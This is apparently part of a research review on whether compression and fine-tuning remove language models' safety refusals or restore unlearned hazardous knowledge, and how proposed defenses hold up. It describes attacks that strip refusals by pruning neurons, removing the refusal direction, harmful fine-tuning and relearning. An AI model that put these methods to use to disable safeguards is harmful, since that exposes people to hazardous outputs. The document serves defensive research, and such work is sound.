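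Another explanation is that refinement changed which way some weights rounded. A tiny update can push a weight across the midpoint between two grid points, and Kaya's experiments showed that particular rounding errors can shift refusals in either direction. Liu and colleagues also refined layers chosen by two pruning scores. These and the original selection all gave an ASR of 5.7% before rounding, but with 4-bit weights and activations the three gave 17.7%, 23.3% and 26.3%, the last of which is worse than with no refinement. Repeating the refinement with different random directions would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

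The appendix adds results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct but no fine-tuning test. Even if refinement does lower the total curvature, it might not protect against fine-tuning. Suppose the total is 1,000, with 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 900 others. Halving the 900 small values would reduce the damage from random changes by 45%, but a training update along the steepest direction would do as much harm as before.

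### Defenses against fine-tuning

Sharpness-aware training considers the worst nearby change instead of the average one. It looks for weights that minimize

the largest value of L(θ + ε) for any shift ε of at most a given size

where L is the training loss. At each step, the program moves uphill to find a bad nearby point, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. An adaptive version, ASAM, scales the permitted shift to the size of each weight.

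Guo and colleagues report that ASAM and LoRA both limited the early loss of refusals during benign fine-tuning by suppressing the rise in safety curvature in the last layers, but that both protected less as the amount of data grew. They attribute this to small changes that accumulate until they overwhelm the link between harmful requests and refusals.

ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss, which contains no term for refusal, so it protects safety only indirectly. It might still help with later compression, because a model in a flatter region should tolerate rounding better on its new task, but whether its refusals would too is untested. LoRA gives no obvious protection against rounding, since it restricts only the training update.

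Neither method stops someone who wants to remove refusals, because that person can simply use ordinary training. In 2024, researchers proposed several ways to prepare a model for hostile fine-tuning before release:

- **Vaccine** disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training, so that it learns to refuse even when later training shifts those signals.
- **Representation noising** tries to make the model's internal representations of harmful content resemble noise, which leaves an attacker less to build on.
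- **Tamper-resistant training** simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less.

Liu and colleagues cite the first two as related work but left them out of their quantization tests. Vaccine seems most likely to help with compression because rounding also disturbs the model's internal signals. But a defense tuned to the shifts that harmful training causes may not cover rounding errors, which usually spread over many more directions.

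### Spreading refusals over more neurons

Removing a small set of neurons can destroy refusals, so a developer might try to make the model less dependent on them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, do this by disabling those neurons while they retrain the model to refuse:

1. They run the model on pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. They select the 1% of neurons in each of two matrices per layer whose activations differ most, disable them, and repeat this four more times.
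2. They switch all the selected neurons back on, freeze their weights, and disable the most important fifth.
3. They train the rest of the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, plus 1,000 harmless examples to preserve general ability.
4. Every 200 steps they disable another fifth, until the model has to refuse without any of the selected neurons.
5. They restore all the neurons, so that the model has both its old means of refusing and the new ones.

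Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked the trained models in three ways. TwinBreak repeats the search in step 1 on the trained model and prunes what it finds. NeuroStrike chooses neurons with linear classifiers. The third attack removes the refusal direction from the activations. Each cell in the table gives the average StrongREJECT score without and then with the defense. A score of 0 means no useful harmful information, and 1 means a specific and convincing answer.

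| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The defense also held up fairly well when TwinBreak pruned three times as many neurons, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39. It also reduced the success rate of reworded harmful requests, from 48% to 18% in Llama-3-8B. General ability changed little in most tests, and the models refused at most 4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. That refusal rate may be misleadingly low, since the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection.

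The choice of which neurons to disable accounts for much of the benefit. In Gemma, the same training without pruning reduced the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and disabling random neurons gave 0.50. Disabling all the selected neurons at the start gave 0.38, while disabling them gradually gave 0.23. A model too damaged to give a useful answer can also score low, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured general ability before the attacks but not after them.

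Their comparison with an older defense, Circuit Breaker, shows how narrow protection can be. Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert its internal states when they begin to lead toward harmful content. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike both attack a model by pruning neurons, but in Llama-3-8B Circuit Breaker cut the TwinBreak score from 0.81 to 0.16 and the NeuroStrike score only from 0.84 to 0.79. A defense against pruning may therefore not work against rounding or training.

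In Addition by Subtraction, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and they don't quantize the models or prune them with an ordinary compression program. Unlike TwinBreak, ordinary pruning doesn't target the neurons that matter most for refusal, so it ought to be easier to withstand when both remove the same share of the weights. But compression often removes half of the weights, far more than these attacks did.

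Spreading refusals out does not by itself protect against quantization, because the average damage from random errors depends on the total curvature, not on how many directions share it. The training would also have to reduce the total curvature or widen the margin by which the model refuses. Spreading refusals out may not stop fine-tuning either. When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights, fine-tuning still broke refusals by changing other weights. An attacker who trains every weight can also weaken the old and new neurons together.

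### Preserving refusals during quantization

Wee and colleagues change the quantizer's objective so that it no longer aims only to reproduce the original outputs. Their method, called contrastive alignment quantization, compares three models: the chat model p_chat, the base model from before post-training p_base, and the quantized model p_quant. It adjusts the rotations and scalings applied before rounding to minimize

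loss = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) − 0.75 × KL(p_base ‖ p_quant)

The first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model on the 500 next tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models' predictions differ most, since these should reflect what post-training changed. The final rounding uses GPTQ.

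The objective rewards exaggerating the effect of post-training, not just preserving it. Suppose the chat model starts a reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the base model does so 20% and 80% of the time. If the quantized model gives "I" a probability of 70%, the loss is −0.28. If it matches the chat model at 90%, the loss is −1.02. At 95%, the loss drops to −1.41, and it keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero.

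Wee and colleagues state that, with equal weight on both terms, the loss is lowest when the quantized and chat models match, but the same example contradicts this. In their tests with equal weights and the full vocabulary, perplexity rose to 69,031, as one might expect from a loss with no lower limit. Restricting the second term to 500 tokens kept perplexity near 8.4. The method can change only the rounding errors, which also limits how far it can overshoot.

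In the main test, models with 4-bit weights and activations answered multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% at full precision, 57.5% when compressed with OSTQuant, the best existing method, and 60.1% with the new method. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-7B (from 48.9% to 49.7%) and Qwen2-7B (from 66.5% to 66.8%). The Llama-3.1 gain may be somewhat inflated, because the method's weighting factor of 0.75 was the best of five tried on that model. Factors of 0.5 and 1 gave 58.1% and 59.0%.

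SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusals, since the abliterated Llama scored as well on it as the original. Wee and colleagues did measure compliance with harmful requests in Qwen2-7B, and their version did better than the other 4-bit versions. Their calibration text came from Wikipedia, so the chat and base models may have disagreed on tokens because of style as much as safety. Adding harmful requests to the calibration text would be a natural improvement.

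### Keeping precision where refusals need it

Xu and colleagues take a more selective approach to the key-value cache, which they developed into a procedure with four steps:

1. Round one layer's cache at a time and measure how many refusals disappear, using at least 50 harmful requests.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals.
3. In the most sensitive layer, compare one rounding grid for the whole layer with a separate grid for each channel.
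4. Use the results to decide which layers stay at 16 bits and which get finer grids.

The third step gives a number called the per-channel reduction:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate grids ÷ refusals lost with one grid)

If one grid loses 40% of refusals and separate grids lose 10%, the PCR is 75%. When the PCR is above 70% and few layers are sensitive, Xu and colleagues recommend one grid for each group of 64 channels, which takes less memory than separate grids. When the PCR is below 30%, finer grids would not help much, so they keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. They combine both methods when the PCR is between 30% and 70%, or when it is higher but many layers are sensitive.

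The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and requires no training. At best it recovered 97% of the lost refusals, and it typically used up to 7% more memory. Its recommendation was right for all nine main models and for one from another family. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the fixed cutoffs would work for many other models.

An engineer would also have to repeat the measurements for the cache format in use. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit format that used evenly spaced values. The formats take up the same space but differ in how finely they distinguish nearby values.

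Neither this procedure nor contrastive quantization would restore refusals that fine-tuning had already removed. A more accurate cache would reproduce the damaged model more faithfully. Fine-tuning the model after an engineer had chosen the settings could also change which layers are sensitive and which channels contain outliers, so the old settings might no longer be right. In contrastive quantization, the pull term would treat the fine-tuned model as the safe reference unless the engineer substituted the original chat model.

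### Repairing a quantized model

Chen and colleagues repair the model after quantization with Q-resafe, which uses the full-precision original as a teacher. It gives both models the same prompts and trains the quantized one with DPO, always treating the original's reply as chosen and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to label the replies. The prompts don't need to be harmful. The method scores the weights as Wei and colleagues did, updates the top-scoring 60%, and recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. It stores the result in the same low-precision format.

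With harmless prompts, the repaired 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 1.8%, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for three methods that train during quantization. At 2 bits, its ASR was 12.4%, compared with at least 36.9% for the other methods. Most of the improvement seems to come from preference training. When Chen and colleagues repaired a model made with LLM-QAT, plain DPO lowered the ASR to 1.5% and Q-resafe to 1.6%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 12.4%. Q-resafe's main advantage over plain DPO was that it took 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 9.6.

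The number of weights it had to update is surprisingly large:

| Share of weights updated | ASR after repair | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Wei and colleagues could destroy refusals by removing fewer than 3% of the weights, but a nearly complete repair here required fixing more than half of them. Quantization disturbs every layer, so fixing only the most important weights may leave too much error elsewhere. The table has no comparison with randomly chosen weights, so we can't tell from it how much the scores contribute to the repair.

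For AWQ, which involves no training, Chen and colleagues instead kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. One setting of their attack on how the model picks its words succeeded 25.1% of the time at full precision, 42.4% with AWQ and 25.0% with the mixed version. If the mixed version also protected 60% of the weights, it would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings.

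Q-resafe may also resist harmful fine-tuning, but the paper leaves unclear whether the repair came before or after the harmful training. With 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama treated with Q-resafe had an attack success rate of 14.1%, compared with 82% to 96% for the other quantized versions. In the published algorithm, Q-resafe takes only the prompts from a dataset and generates new replies. If the experiment followed that algorithm, the repair trained the model on the original model's refusals instead of the harmful answers. The result would then show that Q-resafe can safely use a contaminated dataset, not that a repaired model withstands later training.

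A direct test would be to repair the model first and then fine-tune it on new data. Guo and colleagues found that even 10,000 extra safety examples did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals at full precision, which gives reason to expect that the repaired model would lose its refusals again. The same question, whether the repair survives later training, applies to Q-realign and ExSQF, which also combine quantization with a safety objective.

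### Why protection may transfer in one direction

The next table lists the changes that the main experiments tested each defense against. A dash means they did not include that kind of change.

| Defense | Tested on compression | Tested on fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training | 4-bit rounding (Liu and colleagues) | Benign data (Guo and colleagues) | Helped with rounding, gave little protection against full fine-tuning |
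| Refinement at shifted weights | 4-bit rounding (Liu and colleagues) | – | Lower ASR, though partly by chance perhaps |
| Deeper safety training | – | Benign data, with LoRA (Bach and colleagues) | Reduced the damage but did not prevent it |
| LoRA and ASAM | – | Benign data (Guo and colleagues) | Helped most with little data |
| Addition by Subtraction | Only pruning aimed at refusals (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko) | – | Much lower attack scores |
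| Contrastive quantization | 4-bit rounding (Wee and colleagues) | – | Small gains, mostly on multiple-choice questions |
| Selective cache precision | Cache rounding (Xu and colleagues) | – | Recovered up to 97% of lost refusals |
| Q-resafe | Rounding to 2–8 bits (Chen and colleagues) | Harmful and benign data, but in an unclear order | Low ASR, resistance to later training unproven |

A defense against fine-tuning has a better chance of helping with compression than the reverse. By the curvature formula, if the steepest direction has curvature λ, a change of norm η can reduce safety by at most ½λη². A random change of the same norm reduces it on average by η²Tr(F) ÷ 2n, which is never larger because the total curvature Tr(F) is at most nλ. Lowering λ enough to make the worst small change harmless therefore also makes random changes of that size harmless. Lowering the average damage does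 not guarantee that the worst case is harmless, because the worst case can be millions of times greater.

Fine-tuning updates the weights repeatedly, so it can also work around a defense, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze layers, while rounding happens only once. A company can measure a compressed model's attack success rate before release, but it can't test every dataset that someone might later use for fine-tuning.

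Still, protection against fine-tuning might not protect against compression. Rounding can move the weights further than a short training run does, so a model could withstand small, targeted changes and still fail after a large, untargeted one. Some defenses may also work by making training harder without making refusals more robust. For example, a defense could leave the model in a region where the gradient toward harmful replies is almost zero. An attacker's training would then progress slowly, but rounding doesn't follow the gradient and could move the model out of that region in one step.

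Researchers could test this on copies of one defended model and one undefended model. They would quantize some copies, prune others, add random noise with the same norm as the rounding error to a third set, and fine-tune the rest on harmless and harmful data for increasing numbers of steps. They could also fine-tune the quantized copies. If a defense withstood fine-tuning at full precision but failed after the weights were rounded, it was probably obstructing training rather than strengthening refusals.

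## What do tests on unlearned models add?

Researchers who study unlearning often quantize one copy of a model and fine-tune another, but few studies of refusals have done both. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a book or facts about biological weapons. Relearning is further fine-tuning that brings the knowledge back. The unlearning methods that best resisted relearning also still worked after quantization, but some methods that survived quantization gave little protection against relearning. Forgetting a fact differs from refusing a request, so these results only partly apply to safety training.

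### Quantization can bring back removed knowledge

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that rounding an unlearned model's weights could restore much of the knowledge it had supposedly lost. An engineer who quantized such a model to save memory could therefore undo much of the unlearning without any training.

Most unlearning methods start from a finished model and minimize

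forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted material. The retain loss keeps the model's other abilities intact, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the unwanted text as a rejected reply. The usual explanation for the recovery is that these methods change the weights so little that rounding erases the edits.

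In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) tried to measure how many edits survive. Their method, FOM-UL, concentrates larger edits in fewer layers by updating only the layers whose gradients are large on the forget data compared with the retain data. They compared it with four other methods on Llama-3.2-1B, including LUNAR, which redirects the model's activations, and SURE, which updates only selected modules.

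The memorization scores below measure how closely a model reproduces the text that unlearning targets, on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80. The last column divides the rise in memorization at 4 bits by the fall that unlearning produced.

| Method | Bin-change fraction | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | Share of unlearning undone at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.7% | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 109% |
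| NPO | 0.9% | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 43% |
| LUNAR | 2.1% | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 | 58% |
| SURE with NPO | 2.8% | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 20% |
| FOM-UL | 5.6% | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 26% |

The bin-change fraction is supposed to be the share of edited weights that land on a different grid point after 4-bit rounding. Methods with a higher fraction generally kept more of their unlearning, but FOM-UL had twice SURE's fraction and did no better at 4 bits.

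The reported fractions are also too low, because they count only edits of at least half a grid step, and smaller edits can also change a weight's grid point. With gradient ascent, the median edit was 0.31 of a half-step, or about 0.155 of a full step. If the weights are evenly spread between grid points, an edit of that size changes the grid point 15.5% of the time. Half of the edits are at least that large, so at least 7.8% of the weights should have changed grid point, more than ten times the reported share. FOM-UL's reported fraction is also hard to reconcile with its median edit of 1.18 half-steps. More than half of its edits should have passed the threshold, unless the two figures cover different sets of weights.

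The 8-bit results are a bigger problem for the idea that rounding erases the edits. An ordinary 8-bit grid is about 18 times finer than a 4-bit one. Gradient ascent's median edit should therefore span nearly three 8-bit steps, and almost none of its edits should disappear. Yet for each method, memorization rose more than half as much at 8 bits as it did at 4 bits. Either something other than erasure restored the knowledge, or some of these measurements are wrong.

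### How forgetting differs from refusing

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge that safety training leaves in place, so that the model behaves as if developers had never trained it on the unwanted data. If this worked, relearning would be harder than harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker would have to supply the missing facts, not just make the model willing to share them.

In practice, some methods mostly hide the knowledge. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) studied models that had learned facts about fictional authors and then unlearned them. They copied an unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. They then did the same with a model that had never seen the facts, and calculated

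erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model ÷ fall with the model that never saw the facts

If the two falls are 0.3 and 1.3, erasure is 0.23, so the original model can still recover most of the fact from those activations. The Unlearning Depth Score is a weighted average of erasure over layers and facts, and runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

One of the eight methods tested trains the model to answer "I don't know", which closely resembles refusal training. The resulting model scored 0.076 overall and less than 0.05 on every type of question except yes-or-no questions, while the best versions of several other methods scored above 0.7. The model had learned not to state the facts but still had them. Shallow unlearning is therefore a better analogy for safety training than successful unlearning.

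Unlearning and safety training can still fail differently. A random rounding error can make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, but it is unlikely to supply a missing name or date. It could bring back an answer only by disturbing whatever was suppressing it. Unlearning edits also tend to be small and brief, whereas safety training is part of a much longer post-training stage, so rounding may erase more of the unlearning.

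### Changing the optimizer

The best candidate for a defense that works against both changes comes from Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*. They left the unlearning objectives alone and changed the optimizer, the rule that turns a loss into changes to the weights. They rank optimizers by how much information about the loss each one uses:

- **Second-order:** Sophia uses estimates of the curvature as well as the gradient.
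- **First-order:** Adam, the usual choice, uses the gradient.
- **Compressed first-order:** 8-bit Adam stores less precise updates. SignAdam and signSGD keep only the sign of each update, so every weight moves by the same amount.
- **Zeroth-order:** this type never computes a gradient. It estimates slopes by comparing the loss at randomly shifted weights, as Liu and colleagues did when they refined refusals.

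They also tested randomized smoothing, which uses gradients but minimizes the average loss over nearby weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + μu) over random directions u

Here μ sets the size of the shift. Zeroth-order training also minimizes a smoothed loss of this kind, because its gradient estimates equal, on average, the gradient of the smoothed loss.

The main experiments used MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text from models of about 7 billion parameters. Lang and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books with either NPO or GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ or fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on some of the forgotten text. The following comparisons are based on their charts. A dash marks a test that the main experiments did not include.

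| Optimizer | Before either test | After 4-bit rounding | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Similar to Adam | Worse than Adam | – |
| Adam | Effective unlearning | Some knowledge returned | Some knowledge returned |
| SignAdam and signSGD | Effective unlearning | Better than Adam | Only occasionally better than Adam |
| Randomized smoothing | Effective unlearning | Better than Adam | Best of the first-order methods |
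| Zeroth-order | Weaker unlearning, lowest utility | Least forgotten knowledge in that comparison | Least forgotten knowledge in that comparison |
| Hybrid | Strongest unlearning in its comparison | Better than Adam, signAdam and sharpness-aware training | Better than the same three |

Lang and colleagues designed the hybrid to avoid the poor utility of pure zeroth-order training. It alternates 20 Adam steps with 20 zeroth-order steps and finishes with a zeroth-order round. Switching every 5 or 100 steps instead made little difference. Using twice as many Adam steps as zeroth-order steps made the result less robust, while the reverse ratio slightly weakened the initial unlearning.

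The hybrid also withstood relearning on two other benchmarks, including WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 40 forgotten examples for increasing numbers of passes. The hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam and sharpness-aware training, although pure zeroth-order training overtook it after many passes. The team tested quantization only on MUSE, so there is no evidence that the hybrid keeps hazardous knowledge out of a quantized model.

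The gains may not come entirely from the optimizer. On MUSE, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs used learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for up to 1,000 steps, while the first-order runs used rates of 0.000005 to 0.00001, with a single pass over the Harry Potter data. The more robust models may simply have changed more during unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already found that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to quantization.

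Randomized smoothing allows a fairer comparison with Adam because both used the same range of learning rates, and it still helped on both tests. Minimizing the average loss over nearby weights therefore seems to help with both rounding and relearning, even though relearning is a targeted change to the weights.

Smoothing cannot fully explain the zeroth-order results, because they were better than those of randomized smoothing. Lang and colleagues suggest that zeroth-order training leads to a different region of weights. To test this, they mixed the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions:

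mixed weights = α × first model + (1 − α) × second model

Recall of the forgotten text stayed stable at every interpolation value α from 0 to 1 between the Adam solution and either sign-based optimizer's solution, but not between the Adam and zeroth-order solutions. This shows that the Adam and zeroth-order solutions are different, but it doesn't explain why one is harder to reverse.

General damage may also explain part of the robustness, since a weaker model recalls less of everything. Lang and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of reasoning and truthfulness for each of six combinations of dataset and unlearning method. The hybrid scored below Adam in five of them. The largest gap was on WMDP with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous topics. The hybrid scored 48.9, compared with 53.4 for Adam and 53.3 before unlearning. In the other four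 cases where the hybrid scored lower, the gap was at most 2.5 points, which seems too small to explain the whole benefit.

### Rounding and relearning in 150 models

Lee, Kim and Jo tested 150 unlearned models with 4-bit quantization and with relearning, which was one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data. That is enough models to check whether those that withstand quantization also withstand relearning, but they don't report this correlation. They wanted to know which of 20 measures of unlearning gives stable results, so they scored the measures rather than the models.

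Their scores do allow a rough comparison of how much each change restored. For each measure, they kept only the models that had preserved at least 80% of their utility and that the measure classified as unlearned. If m is a model's memorization score before rounding and m′ its score afterward, stability under quantization is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| ÷ (|m′| + |m|)

Rounding changed extraction strength and ROUGE scores only slightly. Extraction strength measures how early in an answer the model can complete the rest word for word, and its average Q was 0.970. If a model with that Q started at 0.100 and its score rose, it would have reached about 0.106. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, and its average Q was 0.934.

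Relearning had a much larger effect. Lee, Kim and Jo compared the rise in an unlearned model's score with the rise in a model that was seeing the facts for the first time:

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned model − rise in new learner| ÷ (|rise in unlearned model| + |rise in new learner|)

For ROUGE, the average R was 0.203. A model with that R would have improved about nine times as much as the new learner, which suggests that the unlearned models still had much of the knowledge. Extraction strength was more stable, with an R of 0.770. Q and R measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable. Still, a group of models can change little under 4-bit rounding but recover quickly when trained on the forgotten data.

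This looks inconsistent with the large recoveries that Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported after quantization, but the strength of the unlearning may explain the difference. Lee, Kim and Jo trained most of their models for 5 or 10 passes with learning rates of up to 0.00005, which would change the weights more than a short run at a low learning rate.

Their data also has a measurement problem that occurs in tests of refusals. Rounding sometimes lowered ROUGE because the model's writing got worse, but an older version of the stability formula counted every drop as good robustness. The symmetric formulas above penalize changes in either direction.

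Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that a high Unlearning Depth Score could replace separate tests of quantization and relearning, because the score changes little under either. That stability makes the score a reliable measure of the model's internal state, but it doesn't justify dropping the other tests, because they didn't check whether the score predicts how much knowledge returns in the model's answers.

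### A method tuned against relearning

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) designed RepSelect, an unlearning method, to resist fine-tuning. They found that ordinary unlearning methods and an attacker's fine-tuning concentrate their changes in the same directions, which the model also uses for general text. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 most prominent directions in the forget data received 34% of the attacker's update, 33% to 41% of the updates from ordinary methods and about 6% of RepSelect's. These percentages count only the part of each update that falls within the directions they analyzed.

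RepSelect computes the gradient on the forget data and finds its 512 strongest directions. It multiplies the part of the gradient along each one by

weakest strength among the 512 ÷ strength of this direction

A direction ten times as strong as the weakest therefore keeps only a tenth of its size. The method applies this scaling to both the input and output sides of each weight matrix, then makes a single update. Before computing the gradient, it trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behavior so that the update can act on it.

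Sondej and colleagues tested several ways of recovering biological-hazard knowledge from unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Every unlearning method had to stop before it changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by more than a fixed amount. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to each token of the correct answers. For fine-tuning, it shows the highest value over 10 passes.

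| Change to the model | Original model | After NPO | After RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit rounding | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on similar hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

Quantizing the RepSelect model recovered none of what the method had removed. Fine-tuning it on similar hazardous facts recovered 1.8 points, about 13% of what had been removed. No other attack recovered more. An attack that trained only in the weaker directions where RepSelect makes its edits recovered 2.7%.

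Sondej and colleagues chose RepSelect's settings by minimizing the answer probability after relearning. They did not tune it against quantization, yet it withstood 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. We would expect this if resistance to relearning carries over to quantization.

However, the experiment has no good control, because NPO had removed so little knowledge within the permitted change that rounding had almost nothing to restore. A better control would be a method that removes as much knowledge as RepSelect but lets the model relearn it easily. If that method also withstood rounding, resistance to relearning would not explain why RepSelect did. The quantization test also covers only one model and one dataset.

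Unlearning withstood harmless fine-tuning better than refusals do. Training on Wikipedia text restored none of the hazardous knowledge, and training on biology pages restored almost none. Those pages don't contain the missing facts. By contrast, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions can be enough to remove most of a chat model's refusals.

Harmless data can still reverse weaker unlearning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned Llama-3.2-1B models on retain data alone, which contains none of the forgotten examples. In the model unlearned with RMU, this raised extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. A model that merely hides knowledge also resembles a refusal-trained model in that harmless fine-tuning can undo its training.

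### Passing one test predicts more than passing the other

An edit can survive rounding simply because it is large, but a large edit may be easy to reverse through training. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared NPO with selective pruning, which removes neurons that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data. In Llama-3.2-3B, pruning moved the weights about 127 times as far as NPO did. After fine-tuning on both forget and retain data, extraction strength still rose more in the pruned model (by 0.257) than in the NPO model (by 0.198). The researchers did not quantize either model, but a weight that pruning has set to zero stays at zero on any quantization grid that includes zero.

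They also looked for a measure that predicts relearning across 30 models. The total distance that unlearning had moved the weights was a weak predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.36 with the rise in extraction strength. A measure of where the changes fell did much better, at −0.78. It compares how closely the squared weight changes match the weights important for the forget data and those important for the retain data:

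alignment gap = cosine(changes, forget importance) − cosine(changes, retain importance)

Without the models made with the paper's own pruning method, which follows the same principle, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the gap. However, the gap mainly separates selective edits from diffuse ones, and it ranks diffuse methods against each other much less precisely.

Lang and colleagues' optimizers fit this pattern. SignAdam and signSGD protected against quantization but only occasionally against relearning. The methods that helped most with relearning (randomized smoothing, zeroth-order training and the hybrid) also helped with quantization. RepSelect, a method tuned only against relearning, withstood quantization too. A relearning test may therefore be useful evidence about quantization, but a quantization test is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

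Refusals should show the same asymmetry if the curvature argument holds. A large enough rounding error could still undo safety training in a model that resists relearning. None of these experiments found a clear example of this, but few were designed to look for one.

It's also uncertain how reliably any method improves resistance to relearning. Sharpness-aware training was designed to do this, but when Sondej and colleagues combined it with NPO, the answer probability after relearning was 15.6%, worse than the 14.8% with NPO alone. They limited how far a method could change the model, which may have prevented sharpness-aware training from working.

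Lang and colleagues did not apply their optimizers to safety training. To test them there, researchers could train one model to refuse with Adam and another with the hybrid optimizer, match the two on initial attack success rate and general ability, and then quantize and fine-tune copies of each. The fine-tuning should include ordinary instructions as well as harmful answers, because a method that keeps facts out of a model might do little to stop harmless data from making it more willing to comply with harmful requests.
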